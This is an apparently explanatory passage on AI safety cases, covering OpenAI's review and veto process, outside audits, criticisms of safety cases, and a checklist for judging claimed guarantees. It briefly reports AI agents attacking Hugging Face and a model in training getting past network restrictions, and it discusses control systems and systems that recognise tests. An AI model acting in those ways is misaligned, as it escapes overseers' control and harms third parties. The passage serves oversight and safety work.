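3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run.
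4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if someone finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could invalidate the case.

The leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model. thezvi would also give the board and ordinary technical staff the power to stop a run, so that it is not held at only one level of management. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, citing the *New York Times*, gives a reason for concern about relying on company leaders. Two employees warned executives that nobody was monitoring new models properly during tests, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.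 The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. A dissent report would put such a warning on record, and the leaders would have to consider it, but they could still overrule it. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security concerns seriously and recognises "a need to move faster".

OpenAI was already introducing the guidelines internally when it published them. On 18 November, it said that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, or from employee use to public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may take part in these decisions. OpenAI also trains its frontier models without live internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI built a control system that can stop output from research models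 within 35 seconds. In September, a model in training got past the network restrictions, and OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days.

Outsiders have gained some access too. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access", though not to details such as its model designs.

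None of this obliges other developers to do the same. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's later proposal for industry-wide capability thresholds does not settle how they would be enforced or what role governments would play. OpenAI published perplexity scores as a possible basis for those thresholds, but outsiders cannot verify the scores because they come from the company's internal code. As thezvi notes, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

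### Arguments for and against safety cases

Companies already use incomplete evidence to decide whether to train and release AI systems, and they will continue to do so with or without a written argument. Writing the argument down makes it easier to criticize. Because DeepMind published each step, its reviewers could identify an undefined term and an unsupported premise, which would have been much harder with only a list of test scores. A safety case also lets developers improve the evidence one part at a time, for example by replacing a tested subclaim with a proved one.

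A neatly structured safety case can make weak evidence look like assurance. In September 2006 a fire destroyed a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that the case had missed serious design flaws, largely because the people responsible for it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. AI developers also have an incentive to start from the conclusion that their models are safe, since they write their own safety cases and want to release the models. They can now also use language models to produce long, fluent safety arguments that nobody in the company fully understands.

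Safety cases also usually cover only the dangers that someone has listed, a weakness that better writing will not fix. thezvi worries that OpenAI's guidelines rely on such lists. The shop can probably list most ways to cheat on refunds, because people have been doing it for a long time. Nobody has comparable experience with systems more capable than their developers, and thezvi doubts that even the full guidelines would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems.

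These objections are good reason not to treat the existence of a safety case as evidence of safety. They are a weaker argument against writing one, because the developer's evidence would have the same gaps without it, and the gaps would be harder to see. A safety case deserves more trust if people who gain nothing from the release have tried to refute it, with enough access to find its flaws and some power to delay the release.

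### Questions to ask of any claimed guarantee

- What exactly is the property, and what observation would count as a breach?
- Which version of the system does the claim cover, with which tools, users and surroundings?
- Which harms does it leave out?
- Which parts are proved, which are tested, and which rest on judgement? Which part does the developer consider weakest?
- If there is a proof, who checked that the specification means what people intended, and what is in the trusted base?
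- If there are tests, how were the inputs chosen, how many were independent, and could the system have recognised them?
- How likely would the same evidence be if the claim were false? Has anyone run the tests on a system known to be unsafe?
- What could defeat several safeguards at once, and what reason is there to think that they fail independently?
- Which changes or discoveries would end the guarantee, and who would notice them?
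- Who tried to refute the claim, what were they allowed to see, and could they publish what they found?
- Who accepted the remaining risk, can that person explain it, and who else could have said no?
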